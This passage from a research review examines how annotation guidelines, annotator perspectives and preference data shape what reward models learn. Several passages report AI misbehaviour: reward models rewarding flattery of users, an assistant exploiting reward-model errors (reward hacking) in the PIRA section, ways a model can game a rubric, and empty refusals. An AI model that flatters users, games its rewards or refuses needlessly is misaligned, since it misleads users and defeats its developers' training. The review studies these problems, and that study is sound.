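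Country is also a weak basis for guessing what someone wants from an assistant. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries as Community Alignment. Participants chose among responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice. The values expressed in the responses varied along two dimensions that researchers often use to compare countries: traditional versus secular, and security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country, but these dimensions did not explain differences between countries on the prompts tested.

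Outsiders can misread individuals too. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside annotators' emotion labels for people's posts with the labels the writers themselves chose. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. Language models matched the writers better than human annotators did on most emotions, but still showed only low to fair agreement.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a small study of how people informally test language models on their own tasks, suggests that judging responses for someone else is also difficult. Human annotators agreed on the better response 94.4% of the time for the original prompts, but only 40.0% of the time after the researchers personalized the prompts for particular users. The 40.0% figure comes from a small sample and has a spread of 43.1 percentage points either way, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

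The personalized prompts often required more reading and had more constraints to track, so the unfamiliar perspective may not be the only cause. The study measured whether outsiders agreed with each other, which doesn't show how often they were right about the user.

### Supplying the missing context

If a prompt leaves out who is asking or why, the developer could supply that information so that annotators don't have to guess. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) studies how adding such context would affect reward models. It also uses the question of why the sky is blue. A scientific answer suits someone who wants the physics, while an answer that begins "Imagine a flashlight" may suit a five-year-old.

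They treat the quality of a response as an average over the situations that could lie behind a prompt. Let p(z) be the probability of context z, and let gap(z) be how much better response A is than response B in that context. Then

overall gap = Σ p(z) × gap(z)

Suppose 70% of people who ask about the sky want the physics, and answer A is 2 points better than answer B for them. The other 30% are asking on behalf of a child, and A is 2 points worse for them. On average, A is better by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 points, so it should win. If annotators wrongly assume that 70% are asking for a child and 30% want the physics, they get −0.8 and choose B, even though they know which answer suits each group.

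Pitis and colleagues prove a limit on the total error:

error ≤ Σ p(z) × |gap(z) − estimated gap(z)| + Σ |estimated gap(z)| × |p(z) − estimated p(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging responses once the context is clear. The second is the error in guessing the context, which has more weight when the context strongly affects the preference. In the blue-sky example, the first sum is 0 and the second is 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6, the full distance between +0.8 and −0.8. Telling annotators the true context would eliminate this error.

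This helps only if the reward model can also use the context. To test that, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one pair, two students ask for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one for a nutrition class and the other for a business competition, so they need different essays. Human checkers agreed with at least 95% of a sample of the labels.

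The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters predicted the preferred response. For the last column, the researchers had trained the model further on data that included the reversals.

| Test | No context | With context | With context, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pairs, context as a short criterion | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Synthetic pairs, context as a scenario | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
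| Arena votes, GPT-4's guess at the context | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Arena votes, GPT-4's guess after seeing the vote | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

The synthetic pairs are meant to be impossible to judge better than chance without context, so the large gains on them mainly show that a reward model can follow a clear description. On the Arena votes, which came from real people, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points when GPT-4 guessed the context from the prompt and the two responses. It rose much more when GPT-4 also saw which response the voter had chosen, but a context written that way can partly reveal the answer. Context may therefore help much more when the user supplies it than when someone else guesses it.

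Reward models can also ignore the context. When the researchers specified that bad responses should score higher, the original model still favored the voter's choice in 64.8% of Arena pairs. Further training reduced this to 51.8%, but a model that followed the instruction should favor that choice in well under 50% of pairs.

One description of a user can help predict that user's choices across many prompts. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses for each. The further-trained reward model predicted 52.8% of these choices with no profile, 80.3% with the correct profile, and 76.2% with a profile that GPT-4 had inferred from 32 earlier choices.

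Real users are probably harder to predict than these invented ones, because people often contradict their own earlier choices, as they did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

### Stereotypes, flattery and unrepresentative judges

The main argument for judging as the user is that the assistant works for the user. An annotator's opinion of traffic policy should not determine how well the assistant helps a candidate who disagrees with it. Taking the user's view also protects people whose opinions or tastes are rare among annotators.

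When annotators can tell little about the user from the prompt, they may rely on stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious user might want a reply that draws on their faith, while another user might find it intrusive. The message doesn't show which kind of user wrote it, so an annotator might guess from the user's dialect or assume that the user is like them.

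Accurate guesses about what a user wants can also lead to bad judgments. A user who shares a weak poem may want to hear that it is wonderful, and an annotator who correctly predicts this will reward flattery.

Asking people for their own preferences doesn't prevent this if they are also the users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines pairs from Arena and from Anthropic's data, in which the judge had typically written the prompt. Three language models all rated the preferred responses more agreeable than the rejected ones in every dataset. Their estimates of the share of responses that agreed with the user inappropriately ranged from 30.6% to 42.1%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. An outside annotator who judges the poem by their own standard has less reason to reward the praise.

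People's preferences can also conflict with their interests. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want humanlike assistants despite evidence of harm, and others who want an assistant to take their side in a political argument.

Annotators who report their own views don't have to guess what users would prefer, but a small paid group then represents everyone. When Weerasooriya and colleagues ran a pilot study on Mechanical Turk without political quotas, 66% of their annotators were Democrats and 23% were Republicans. Among the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. If most annotators dislike car bans, an assistant could learn to write weaker speeches in favor of car bans than for other causes, even though the developer never decided that it should.

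Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a response particularly affects that group. Legal limits on OpenAI's hiring would make this hard. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest training models that can adapt to different groups' preferences, but someone must decide which groups to include and whether people can opt out.

Current assistants may already reflect a narrow set of values. When Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models in English, the models' answers covered only 41% of the value scores the researchers had calculated for survey participants. That figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model. Participants did so 35% of the time in India and 61% of the time in the United States.

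The campaign speech is easy to judge as the user would, because the user says in the prompt what they want. The developer can decide separately whether its policy allows such speeches. Requests for comfort or moral advice are harder, and for those it may be better to ask people to judge replies to their own messages.

A developer can test whether annotators are an adequate substitute for users by having some users choose between responses to their own prompts. It could then show the same pairs to two groups of annotators, asking one group which response the user would prefer and the other which they prefer themselves. If the first group doesn't match the users' choices more often than the second, the instruction to judge as the user isn't making the labels more accurate.

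## What reward models learn from different guidelines

To measure how guidelines affect a reward model, a developer could have two groups of annotators label the same pairs of responses under different guidelines, then train one reward model on each group's labels. The developer would compare the two models on new pairs and use each one to train an assistant.

The new pairs would need labels from both groups, because each reward model should do best on the standard it learned. Suppose the two guidelines lead to opposite choices on 20% of pairs, and each reward model correctly predicts 75% of its own group's labels. If its accuracy is the same on every kind of pair, it will correctly predict 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the other group's labels. The ten-point drop comes from the difference between the two standards.

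No published study appears to have run this whole experiment with human annotators, but several have run parts of it.

### Changing an AI annotator's guidelines

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the guidelines but used a language model as the annotator. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct used six sets of instructions to score responses to the same prompts on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers turned each set of scores into 30,000 preference pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. The table shows the trained models' average scores on five benchmarks.

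| Instructions to the AI annotator | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the model before preference training) | 34.0 |
| Score one response at a time, no guidelines | 43.5 |
| Compare two responses, no guidelines | 41.5 |
| Compare two, with general guidelines | 41.3 |
| Compare two and explain | 41.8 |
| Compare two and explain, with general guidelines | 41.2 |
| Compare two and explain, with detailed guidelines for each task | 40.3 |

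General guidelines made almost no difference, and the average was 0.9 points lower with detailed guidelines than with general ones. He and colleagues conclude that simple instructions work better because they draw on the annotator's own judgment.

This conclusion may not apply to a developer's guidelines for people. Language models wrote the detailed guidelines in this experiment, and He and colleagues suspect that flaws in these checklists narrowed what the annotator considered. The benchmarks also measured general ability, not whether the trained model followed the guidelines. A company whose guidelines require short refusals or well-commented code needs to know whether its assistant now produces them, and general benchmark scores may not reflect either.

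The experiment also didn't use a reward model, since DPO trains the assistant directly. The annotator's scores determined which responses formed a pair, so the six training sets may have contained different pairs.

### Relabeling the same pairs

Movva and colleagues kept the same responses but relabeled Arena votes that had favored harmful content over a refusal. Training on the corrected data improved safety on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 37% with no loss of overall performance.

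The relabeling imitates a new guideline for voters to prefer a refusal when the alternative is harmful. Because the responses stayed the same, the relabeling is good evidence that such a rule can change what a reward model learns. But real voters would follow the rule less consistently, and the rule might also affect their other choices.

In *Safe RLHF*, the reward model for helpfulness and the cost model for harm also learned different standards from the same pairs, this time with human labels. However, Dai and colleagues varied the quality annotators judged, not the amount of detail in their guidelines.

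The cost model also learned from the annotators' safe-or-unsafe labels, not just their rankings. Dai and colleagues imagined a response exactly on the boundary, with a cost of zero, and treated each label as a comparison with it. For a response with cost C, this adds

−log sigmoid(C) if annotators marked it unsafe

−log sigmoid(−C) if they marked it safe

to the training loss. An unsafe response with a cost of 2 adds only 0.13, while an unsafe response with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. An ordinary Bradley-Terry score has no such fixed point, so one yes/no question in the guidelines gave the model information that comparisons alone could not.

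### The same guidelines, different people

OpenAI tested how well InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of labelers they hadn't been trained on, with all labelers following the same guidelines. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% for labelers in the training groups to 69.6% for the group left out.

The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of what this drop means. If the unseen group reversed the learned standard on a share d of comparisons, accuracy would be

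0.724 × (1 − d) + 0.276 × d = 0.696

so d is about 6%. The groups apparently shared most of what the reward model had learned.

The result doesn't show that the guidelines produced this shared standard. The labelers had all passed the same screening and could ask questions in the same chat room, and they may have had similar tastes before OpenAI hired them. A reward model that learned a common shortcut, such as preferring longer responses, would also predict new labelers' choices well. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have needed a second group of similar people who followed different guidelines.

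### Testing labels against 21 principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how much freedom annotators have when principles don't settle a comparison, and whether reward models learn to use that freedom in the same way. They examined Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and the PKU-SafeRLHF data in four steps:

1. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked members of the public how an AI should behave. The principles included being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech.
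2. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged each principle separately. It chose the response that followed the principle better, or neither.
3. They sorted the pairs into three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other. In a conflict, two principles favor different responses. In a case of indifference, no principle favors either.
4. They checked how often the human label went against a consensus.

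Suppose someone with a headache asks for advice. "Take an aspirin" better follows the principle of being helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. These principles conflict, so the annotator has to decide which matters more. If every relevant principle favored the same response and the annotator chose the other, Buyl and colleagues would call that arbitrary discretion.

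Principles conflicted in only about 15% to 20% of pairs. The table shows how often people and models went against a consensus. It excludes pairs on which they expressed no preference.

| Who or what chose | Anthropic's data | PKU's data |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% |
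| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The reward models' rates were close to the human rates but somewhat lower, especially on Anthropic's data. If some of the human choices were random mistakes, one would expect this gap, because a reward model learns from many labels and can average out some of the noise.

Buyl and colleagues then used the conflicts to rank the principles. When two principles disagreed, the one that favored the annotator's choice counted as the winner, and the researchers used a formula like Bradley-Terry to turn the wins into a weight for each principle. In Anthropic's data, annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful and obedient ranked near the bottom, as expected for a task about harm.

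Two rankings can be compared by counting the pairs of principles they put in opposite orders. Twenty-one principles make 210 pairs, and a random ranking would reverse about half of them. On Anthropic's data, the Llama-based reward model reversed 14.3% of the pairs (about 30) compared with the human ranking, and the assistant trained with that reward model reversed 71.2% (about 150). For Mistral, the reward model reversed 20.5% and the assistant 43.9%.

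RLHF therefore did not transfer the human priorities to these assistants. Their rankings were already about as far from the human ones before RLHF, at 69.0% for Llama and 39.1% for Mistral, so RLHF did not cause most of the mismatch.

The method may exaggerate this failure. Buyl and colleagues measured an assistant's priorities by showing it two responses and asking which was better, but RLHF trains an assistant to write responses, not to judge them. Llama-3 chose against a consensus about two-thirds of the time even before RLHF, which could mean it was bad at judging. Scoring the responses each assistant wrote would better test what it had learned.

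Some of the human choices against a consensus may not have been arbitrary. GPT-4o defined each consensus, so its own near-zero rate of choosing against one mainly shows that its judgments were consistent. A consensus can rest on one principle when the other 20 favor neither response, so a single mistake by GPT-4o can create one. Buyl and colleagues chose the principles after the datasets existed, and the annotators had never agreed to follow them. Anthropic's researchers had also disagreed with its annotators on about 37% of a sample, so a rate of 28.9% is not surprising.

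The PKU data also includes annotators' answers to different questions about the same responses. Compared with the ranking of principles implied by their overall preferences, the ranking implied by their helpfulness labels reversed 25.6% of pairs of principles, and the ranking implied by their safety labels reversed 32.1%. Reward models trained on the overall preferences reversed about 16%. Changing the question thus seems to have altered the priorities more than replacing the annotators with a reward model did, though each figure has a standard error of about four points.

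### Better guidelines or better data

Nvidia's HelpSteer3 results show how hard it is to tell whether a reward model is better because of its guidelines. Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the wrong response may differ from the right one by a single word. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

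| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, general, science and code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, all tasks | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, code only | 73.5% | 72.0% |

The best HelpSteer3 models beat the one trained on the earlier dataset by about five points on each benchmark. But when Nvidia expanded the guidelines, it also hired specialists, collected more than four times as many comparisons, used harder prompts, and had newer models write the responses. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

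The guidelines may have had a more specific effect on the code results. Annotators for code had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. The reward model trained only on their labels scored 94.0% on RM-Bench when the right response was longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, but 52.2% when the reverse was true. On JudgeBench's coding problems it scored 54.8%, the same as the model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which contained no coding prompts.

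Wang and colleagues attribute the weak coding results to a mismatch between the benchmarks and Nvidia's guidelines. The benchmarks reward only correct code, and correct solutions to competitive programming problems often lack comments. An annotator following Nvidia's guidelines might reasonably prefer a readable solution with a small bug. However, the code responses were also the longest in the dataset, so the model may instead have learned to give longer responses higher scores.

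The same guidelines can also produce reward models that respond differently to length. HelpSteer3 annotators were supposed to consider length only when everything else was equal. Yet the reward model for English tasks chose a short correct response over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, and over a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For the model trained on other languages, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two groups of annotators worked for different vendors and judged different prompts, so the written rule did not fully determine what the models learned from their labels. Wang and colleagues think this difference may explain why training on both sets of labels together worked worse than training on either alone.

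The assistants ranked differently from the reward models used to train them. The reward model trained on other languages had the best RM-Bench score, but RLHF with it raised an assistant's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, only from 62.4 to 69.8. The English reward model raised it to 87.0, and an older Nvidia reward model raised it to 80.7. Two other tests ranked the assistants in the same order. AI judges score these tests and may favor longer answers, so the English reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher could have helped. Comparing reward models on held-out pairs is therefore not enough to predict which guidelines will produce the better assistant.

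### A guideline for each comparison

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used guidelines specific to each comparison. A language model first described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what the user probably wanted. It then wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators checked and edited this information before choosing a response.

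Under a general protocol, the annotators also had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having a language model run it. They could consult language models for other help, which Nvidia had banned, but had to make the decision themselves.

Liu and colleagues used these human labels to guide AI annotators. After training a reward model, they looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. For each such pair, they retrieved eight similar pairs when the model gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, when p was higher. They therefore retrieved four pairs when p was 0.6 and one when it was 0.9. AI annotators labeled the new pairs after seeing human-labeled examples of the same kind.

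The final dataset had 26 million pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model listed, which had 70 billion, averaged 73.8. When the researchers varied parts of their method, the human labels, the AI labels guided by them and the annotation protocol all mattered. This is some of the best evidence that a careful protocol improves a reward model, but the protocol covered research tools and checking as well as the standard for choosing a response, so the improvement may not come from the standard alone.

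Liu and colleagues also warn against relying on one benchmark. Among 31 leading open reward models, raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results on newer tests. This weakens the evidence about ratings and preferences from HelpSteer2-Preference, because its leading methods differed by only a point or two on RewardBench.

### When standards conflict

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model should give similar scores to two responses if annotators split evenly between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences* by training reward models on HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, using either one combined label per pair or every annotator's label. Even the models trained on every label predicted about as large a score gap for pairs that annotators disagreed on as for pairs they agreed on.

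Combining labels hides the disagreement between annotators, but this can't explain the result for models trained on every label. The models may have relied on features that most annotators like, even when they disagree about other things.

Suppose half the annotators want a cautious assistant and half want a bold one. Response A is cautious and has headings, while response B is bold and has none. The cautious group rates A's content 2 points above B's, the bold group rates it 2 points below, and both groups add 0.5 points for A's headings. The cautious group then chooses A with probability sigmoid(2.5), or 92%, and the bold group with probability sigmoid(−1.5), or 18%. The average is 55%, so a reward model fitted to the pooled choices would score A about 0.2 points above B.

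The preferences about caution cancel out, so the whole gap comes from the headings. Conflicting guidelines could have the same effect if a developer mixed the resulting labels. The reward model would still learn a consistent preference about formatting, but not about the question the guidelines addressed.

### Recovering what a dataset rewards

To check whether a reward model learned the intended standard, developers can identify the features it rewards. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this for an open reward model trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons and other data. They also had an earlier version of the model, trained without Anthropic's comparisons.

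GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets, and the other 17 included tone and eloquence. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to the score:

score = effect of the prompt + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + ...

Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. Before training on Anthropic's comparisons, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one whose other features were the same. After training, it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model therefore learned much of what Anthropic wanted, even though the annotators had mostly interpreted "harmful" for themselves.

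The model's agreement with the human choices rose from 57% to 74%. It still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier version had got right. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but some of it may be due to bad labels. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human label for only 34% of the pairs that both versions got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right. It also labeled 73% of all pairs as having no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

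GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the annotators wrong. The researchers acknowledge that different AI labelers sometimes disagree about the features. They also rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while trying to preserve the meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell by three points, and a more positive tone in the rejected response made errors slightly more likely.

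*SEAL* requires researchers to list the features in advance, but the program that Movva and colleagues used does not. It found up to 32 recurring differences between responses in each dataset, and a typical pair had about four of them.

These short lists recovered about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. They also fit many of the annotators' stated reasons. In 5,000 pairs with written explanations, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the differences found in that pair, compared with 33.3% for differences chosen at random.

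The lists also show why mixing datasets can be risky. Reddit users rewarded jokes and informal language, which Anthropic's and PRISM's annotators disliked. A developer who combines these datasets mixes several audiences' standards, usually without giving the reward model a label for which standard applies.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis et al. (2025) compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can reveal unwanted biases. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) go further by expressing a preference model's inferences in ordinary language so that people can edit them. A developer could compare the recovered principles with its guidelines. If the guidelines put accuracy first but the list of principles starts with "uses more headings", something went wrong between writing the guidelines and training the model.

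These methods find patterns in annotators' choices but can't establish the reasons for them. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that two alternatives usually differ in many ways at once. If accurate responses in a dataset also tend to be longer, the choices alone may not show whether annotators valued accuracy or length.

### Showing the guidelines to the grader

An ordinary reward model sees the prompt and the response but not the guidelines, so it has to infer the standard from examples. Xue (2025), in *PIRA*, puts an evaluation instruction in front of each prompt and response. A language model wrote a set of these instructions, and people reviewed them. Training picks one at random for each comparison, and the finished model averages the scores it gives under several:

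score = (1/K) × (score under instruction 1 + ... + score under instruction K)

Using K = 6 makes scoring take six times as much computation. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding an instruction raised accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0% on a cleaned version of Anthropic's data and from 67.2% to 69.2% on Reddit data. Averaging over instructions and adding a second averaging step raised accuracy further, to 75.5% and 70.5% respectively.

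*PIRA* also reduced reward hacking in a small experiment. Xue trained an assistant with a weak penalty for moving away from its starting point and used a larger reward model to check its progress. The larger model's scores kept rising when the assistant was trained with *PIRA*, but rose and then fell when it was trained with an ordinary reward model, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit that model's errors.

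The instructions described a good response in general terms and were not the rules that annotators had followed. Xue suggests that the instructions help because, without them, a new reward model has to learn what scoring means as well as which responses people prefer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reward model would follow a new guideline. The research on context-aware reward models gives some reason for doubt, since those models often favored the usual winner even when instructed to prefer bad responses.

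In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) gave three language models the same instructions that human experts had used to mark diseases, chemicals and other terms in medical abstracts. They compared the models' labels with the experts' using the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every term and marks nothing else.

On one set of disease labels, the guidelines raised GPT-5's score from 0.46 to 0.73 and DeepSeek's from 0.31 to 0.55. The gains were smaller where the models had already done well without guidelines. On another dataset, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Models that reasoned before answering followed the guidelines better.

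Kim and colleagues also had the models revise the guidelines after seeing their mistakes on ten documents. In one case, GPT-5 kept missing conditions in a list of a patient's symptoms, so it added a rule to mark each one. The rule caught most of the missed conditions in the ten documents but also caused some false alarms. Revision usually raised the F1 score on new documents by only 0.01 to 0.03.

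Guidelines helped in the term-marking study, where the test measured the standard they described, but did little in *AIR*, where the test measured general quality. Marking terms is simpler than comparing responses, but the contrast suggests that a developer who wants to know whether its guidelines work should test them against labels from people who understand and apply them.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

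In rubric-based training, an AI grader decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the developer's weights turn the answers into a reward:

reward = points earned / points available

The ibuprofen question shows how the weights express a guideline's priorities. Suppose a response earns 3 points for the correct daily maximum and 1 point each for advice on spacing doses, what not to combine them with, and when to see a doctor. The thorough response with the wrong maximum and the response that gives only the correct maximum then tie, with 3 of 6 points each. The response with the correct maximum wins by 5/8 to 3/8 if the maximum is worth 5 points, but loses by 3/5 to 2/5 if it is worth 2.

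As with attribute ratings, the developer can see why a response scored well and can change the weights without new human labels. OpenAI's rule-based rewards were an early version of this approach.

A model can also learn to satisfy the rubric without giving a better answer. It could earn the last point with "see a doctor if you are worried", which doesn't tell the user which symptoms matter. It could list several daily maximums, and the grader might give it credit because one of them is right. The developer can add a criterion against each trick, but the rubric then gets longer and has the same problems as long guidelines.

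Rubrics can fail in a less obvious way when every response earns full marks. All the responses then get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the best one, even if a person could easily choose it.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) avoids a fixed scale by comparing responses with one another. It uses human annotations to train AI agents to handle sensitive information. For each prompt, annotators choose the better of two responses, mark whether each one leaks private information or omits something the task requires, and explain their answers in writing. A generative reward model trained on these annotations is one of the project's two sources of reward. The researchers have it judge each pair in both orders and average the results, so that neither response benefits from appearing first.

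The two yes/no questions address the problem Anthropic had with empty refusals. An agent that reveals nothing never leaks a secret, but annotators can mark it down for leaving out what the user needed.
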